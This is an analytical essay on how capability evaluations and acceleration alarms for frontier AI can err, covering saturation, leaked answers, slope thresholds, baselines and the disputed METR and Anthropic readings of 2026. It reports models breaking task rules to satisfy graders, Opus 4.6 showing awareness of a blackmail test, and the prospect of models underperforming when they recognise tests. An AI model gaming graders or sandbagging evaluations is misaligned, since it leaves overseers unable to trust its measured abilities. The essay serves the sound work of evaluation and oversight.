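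Anthropic has described two choices it made about how to measure its models' abilities. In one set of biology questions, Opus 4 scored 0.45 when Anthropic averaged its answers and 0.81 when it took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which answer was right. In some programming tasks, newer models often broke the rules when prompted to keep improving their work, and the grader accepted the results. Anthropic concluded that these scores reflected both ability and willingness to break instructions, so it dropped those versions of the tasks.

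A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that a better model can't score much higher, which hides further progress. On one long virology task, Anthropic's models from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview scored 0.83, 0.89, 0.85, 0.79 and 0.81, with no sign of a trend. Most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology saturated in the same way, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which calls a high score on them "highly ambiguous". By Opus 4.6, Anthropic's automated tests for the state-programme threshold had already triggered an alarm, and Anthropic considered them too saturated to rule much out.

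A model may also have seen a test's answers during training. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 gave the correct answer to a mathematics problem even though its working led to a different number, which suggests it had memorised the answer. Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is and so trigger the alarm too early.

Weak elicitation (poor prompts, too few attempts or no tools) does the opposite, and repeating a weak test many times makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

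Anthropic partly offsets this by testing several versions of each model from different stages of training and using the highest score. But the highest score tends to overestimate ability. If five versions were equally able and their errors independent, it would be 1.16 standard deviations too high on average. With a standard deviation of half a doubling, that equals more than two months of progress at the trend rate. Overestimating is the safer error, but its size depends on how many versions the company happens to test.

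The most worrying bias would come from models that recognise a test. Anthropic examined Opus 4.6 in a scenario that tempts a model to commit blackmail, using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words. The output very often contained signs that the model recognised the test, even when it had not written this in its response.

That measurement may overstate how often the model was aware. Anthropic counted a run as showing awareness if the tool reported it for any of 50 sampled words or word fragments. If the tool were wrong only 1 percent of the time, independently for each sample, it would report awareness in 39 percent of runs by an unaware model. The scenario also tested behaviour rather than ability, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 hid any dangerous skill. But if a model did underperform whenever it recognised a test, all its scores would be too low, and every alarm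 based on them would be late.

| Problem | Kind of error | Effect on the alarm | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups in human trials | Noise | Early or late | More participants |
| Too few long tasks | Noise, but shared between models | Early or late | More tasks, not more runs |
| Changed time limits or graders | Bias in comparisons | Early or late | Retesting an older model under the new conditions |
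| Scoring rule | Bias | Early or late | Fixing the rule before the test |
| Saturated test | Bias | Late, if developers still rely on the test | Harder tests |
| Leaked answers | Bias | Early | New, unpublished questions |
| Weak elicitation | Bias | Late | Better tools and more skilled testers |
| Highest score of several versions | Bias | Early | Correcting for the number of versions |
| Model underperforms when it recognises a test | Bias | Late | More realistic tests and checks of the model's internal activity |

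Biases in opposite directions may cancel, but a developer can't rely on that. Leaked answers matter less once a test is saturated, while saturation and models' awareness of being tested are likely to matter more as models improve, and both make alarms late. A developer who expects late alarms should lower the alarm threshold by its best estimate of the bias, on top of the allowance for noise.

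## Alarms on the pace of AI progress

An alarm on an indicator's level ignores how fast the indicator is rising. If time horizons began to double every two months instead of every four, a margin meant to cover six months of progress would cover only three. Some AI developers have therefore added a threshold on the *slope*, the speed at which the indicator rises. Errors that all models share distort the slope less than the level, but measuring the slope takes several readings, and a developer produces only a few record-setting models a year.

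### A doubling, or five times for three months

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a rule of this kind, which the company reworded in April 2026 after readers said it could be clearer. Under the April wording, Anthropic has reached the threshold if it observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant contributions from AI, and if automated research plausibly explains much of the doubling. Twice the rate means as much progress in one year as in two years at the old pace. A company whose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year would need 81-fold growth in a year.

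By July the threshold was harder to reach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest pace the company has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. If the expected pace is 15 points a year and the fastest sustained pace was 20, the threshold rises from 30 points a year to 40.

OpenAI's policy describes a leap as large as the one from its model o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. Google DeepMind's mentions only progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". From these, Anterola and colleagues derived a common minimum that all three companies should be able to accept: a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They would check it in three steps:

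1. Measure progress with the ECI, which can take in harder benchmarks as old ones saturate.
2. Fit a trend line to the company's scores over a fixed period, either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. Its slope is *r*₀.
3. Compare the company's newest record model with its latest record model that is at least three months older.

The alarm rings if

$$\frac{C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}}{t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}}} \ge 5\,r_0$$

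where *C* is a model's score and *t* its release date.

Anterola and colleagues treat this as equivalent to Anthropic's doubling in that both add 12 extra months of progress. Three months at five times the normal pace bring 15 months of progress, and a year at twice the pace brings 24. The equivalence holds only for those durations. A company that progressed four times as fast as before for a whole year would gain 36 months without setting off the common alarm.

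The threshold is also very high in absolute terms. Five times a pace of 15 points a year is almost 19 points in three months. In Epoch AI's tables, the record took 14 months to rise 17 points, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

Infrequent releases could hide even a burst that fast. Suppose a company releases one record model a year and progresses at the normal pace for nine months and at five times that pace for three. The new model scores 30 points more than the last one, so the rule gives a ratio of two, which doesn't trigger the alarm. Anterola and colleagues would rather use the date a model became available inside the company, and they warn that a developer could delay a release to avoid crossing the threshold.

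They tried the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145. That is a pace of 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the baseline of 16.4. Compared with Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, the ratio is 3.29. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's own estimates for the model ranged from 1.86 to 4.28. All of these ratios are below five, and nearly all are above two.

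Their rule has other limitations, most of which they state. It measures past progress, because a company makes the gains in a new model before that model can help with research. The choice of benchmarks affects the scores, though it has had fairly little effect on the slope. Scores also depend on how much computing power a model may use to answer and on the software around it. If more computing power or better software also helps older models, somebody has to recalculate the baseline.

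### Can three models reveal a doubling?

Take a baseline of 15 ECI points a year and three record models in three months, six weeks apart. If scores scatter around the true trend with a standard deviation of *s*, the fitted slope has a standard error of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum (t_i - \bar t)^2}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{0.125^2 + 0 + 0.125^2}} = 5.7\,s$$

where the times are in years. The middle model has no influence on the slope, so the two-model comparison that Anterola and colleagues propose has the same error.

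The standard error is 5.7 points a year with a scatter of one point, and 11.3 with a scatter of two. A doubling adds 15 points a year, which noise can easily hide. A fivefold rise adds 60, more than five standard errors even in the noisier case.

Epoch AI's table of record models gives an idea of the real scatter. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, appeared in September 2024. These are the first four models on its list, compared with the best-fitting line of that slope:

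| Model | Release | ECI | Distance from the line | Spread implied by Epoch's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | −1.2 | 1.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | +1.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | −0.9 | 1.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | +0.9 | 1.0 |

The models' distances from the line have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the intervals imply the same figure on average. With only four models, the true scatter could be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.5 points. A list of records also leaves out models that happened to score low, which makes the scatter look smaller than it is. The newest models' scores can be the least certain. In Epoch AI's table from late 2025, the interval for Gemini 3 Pro, then the latest record, implies a standard deviation of about two points if it is also a 90 percent interval. A slope alarm depends on the newest models,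 so two points is the safer assumption.

Suppose the developer accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chances of detecting a doubling from the three models are then as follows:

| Scatter | Standard error, free line | Chance of detection | Standard error, joined line | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5.7 | 84% | 3.6 | More than 99% |
| 1.2 points | 6.8 | 71% | 4.3 | 97% |
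| 2 points | 11.3 | 37% | 7.2 | 67% |

A free line may start at any height. The last two columns force the new line to begin on the old one, at the date of the first of the three models. This makes sense if a change of pace bends the trend without breaking it. The slope then depends on each reading's full distance from the bend, and its standard error falls to

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{0.125^2 + 0.25^2}} = 3.6\,s$$

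Joining the lines lowers the error exactly as much as waiting six more weeks for a fourth model and fitting an unconstrained line to all four models.

The gain is smaller if the developer is unsure of the old line's height at the bend, because each point of error there changes the estimated new slope by 4.8 points a year. If the developer fitted the old line to 11 models with a scatter of 1.2 points, that height is uncertain by about 0.7 points, and the chance of detecting a doubling falls from 97 to about 87 percent. A sudden jump causes a larger error. If one new training method lifted every later model by two points, the joined line would appear almost 10 points a year steeper, although the pace had not changed.

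AI progress can jump as well as accelerate. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of progress and found acceleration in three. Two separate lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Because a jump can look like a faster pace when the lines before and after it are forced to meet, a developer should also fit lines that don't have to meet, and be suspicious if only the joined lines show a faster pace.

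The same arithmetic gives a rough interval for Mythos Preview. With a scatter of 1.2 points in each of the four scores that Anterola and colleagues used, the 95 percent interval around 2.66 runs from about 2.0 to 3.6. The choice of baseline can explain the gap between 2.66 and five, which is too large to be noise alone.

### The baseline decides the answer

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90 percent. Mythos Preview's pace of 43.6 points a year is 2.9 times the later rate and 5.4 times the earlier one, and only the second multiple would set off the common alarm. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic and Epoch AI build their indexes from different benchmarks. But Anterola and colleagues allow a baseline that goes back to 2018, so a company and its auditor could follow the same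 rule, choose different baselines and reach opposite conclusions.

Time horizons have the same problem, because METR's doubling time is shorter the later one starts counting. Suppose new models showed a doubling time of 60 days:

| Baseline starts in | Old doubling time | New pace relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.3 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.2 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 1.5 times |

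An alarm for a doubled pace would ring with the first two baselines but not with the third. Even with a fixed starting year, the baseline is somewhat uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's corrected doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95 percent interval from 104 to 158. A doubling time of 60 days would therefore be between 1.7 and 2.6 times as fast as the baseline.

A recent baseline has the advantage of describing how AI companies work now, so it suits an estimate of the time left before a harm threshold. For detecting acceleration it has a serious fault, because it may already include the acceleration. Suppose the pace grows by half every year, starting from 15 points. One developer compares each year with the first and another with the average of the previous two years:

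| Year | Points gained that year | Relative to the first year | Relative to the previous two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | – | – |
| 2 | 22.5 | 1.5 times | – |
| 3 | 34 | 2.25 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 | 51 | 3.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 5 | 76 | 5.1 times | 1.8 times |

The developer with the moving baseline measures 1.8 every year and never reaches two, even when progress is five times as fast as at the start. This is why Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed period.

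Anthropic's July rule partly protects against this, since it counts the fastest earlier pace only if AI contributed little to it. But somebody has to decide when AI's contribution became significant. In August, according to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident that its 2025 speed-up came from factors other than AI. If that faster period covered three model generations, its pace could become the new baseline, and progress would have to be twice as fast as that baseline to set off the alarm.

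The acceleration measured in 2024 may partly reflect measurement error. Epoch AI found an acceleration, and METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024, but the two results may not be independent. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that people build benchmarks with current models in mind, so both indicators may share an error. One error of this kind would affect mainly the newest models. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the successful runs on METR's tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate. Only recent models can complete many tasks that long, so counting those runs would make recent progress look faster than it was.

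### What bent the trend

Faster growth in computing power can also speed up AI progress. In Anthropic's example, if computing power grew 27-fold a year instead of threefold, with training methods improving as before, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and progress would double without any automation. Hiring many more researchers might have a similar effect.

A combined indicator can accelerate even when none of its parts does. Todd (2026) describes this for revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue has grown three to four times a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share grows. The record ECI score could behave the same way. If the leading developer gains 12 points a year and a rival ten points behind gains 20, the rival takes the lead after 15 months, and the record's pace jumps from 12 to 20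 points a year. Giving each company its own baseline, as Anterola and colleagues do, avoids this.

To find out whether AI caused a real acceleration, they suggest checking whether the company's use of computing power departed from its trend at the same time, and whether scores on tests of AI research also rose faster. They add that faster progress may deserve a response whatever its cause, since other dangers also arrive sooner. This is clearly right for a developer with a six-month lead time, because safeguards will be just as late if the extra speed came from hardware. The cause matters for predicting what comes next, because an acceleration due to AI may cause further acceleration, while growth in hardware will eventually be limited by money and power.

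Researchers' productivity is an imperfect proxy for the pace of AI progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this means each researcher's output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He says this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. Even if he is right, doubling output need not double the pace of progress. If progress depended equally on research effort and on computing power for experiments, doubling the effort alone would raise the pace by only about 41 percent.

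### A quarter of the research, but no doubling

In September 2026, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its pace. That month it also published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

The two findings are compatible, because the 26 percent figure fits both a modest acceleration and a doubling of speed. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, one task after another, the whole would take 74 percent as long, making it 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with the work that people lead. If that help made people 1.5 times as fast, the whole would be about twice as fast as before.

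The two figures also describe different periods, because a model's scores reflect research from the months before its release, when Claude was leading much less of the work. This makes the index more useful as an early signal, and people who worry about runaway acceleration pay most attention to how fast it is rising. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and has nearly automated it by the end of that year.

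Two readings are a weak basis for such a forecast. A straight line through 1 and 26 percent reaches 51 percent in February 2027, while the S-shaped curve that people often use to model the spread of a technology reaches 92 percent in the same month. Leading more tasks also does not guarantee faster progress if the remaining tasks limit the overall pace.

### The readings of November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

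That interval does not account for the analyst's choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and 1.4 when it included every developer's models. METR suggested that the lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

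Including new unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. With public models alone, thezvi argues, one could still see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Outsiders who apply a slope rule to released models may therefore detect an acceleration months after the company could.

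METR's baseline begins in March 2024, at about Epoch AI's date for the previous acceleration. If the two indexes move similarly, twice the baseline pace would be well over three times the pace of 2023. But Infobae reports that METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Under Anthropic's rule, that guess also affects the baseline. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. Progress would then be only about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, so on this reading the doubling in Anthropic's rule hasn't happened yet. Ajeya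 Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read the same evidence and the policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

There was a similar disagreement about the summer. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner writes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

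In its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and a week later added that this had happened before. On 10 November it declared the threshold met.

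Basing that decision on expected progress avoids the delay in benchmark scores, but makes the decision depend on forecasts that outsiders can't see. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal of evidence from METR's report, saying that details of what drives the speed-up could help competitors speed up too. He promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

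The dispute over 1.9 and 1.97 comes largely from setting the alarm exactly at the level of concern. If the true ratio is two, an unbiased measurement will fall below it half the time, however many models the company tests. METR's interval implies roughly even odds that the true ratio is above two, so the alarm would go off if the company had to rule out a doubling, but not if someone had to prove one. A slope threshold needs a margin, just as a level threshold does. An alarm at 1.5 times the baseline would have left room for measurement error, and thezvi notes that Anthropic's own estimate had reached at least 1.5 by September.
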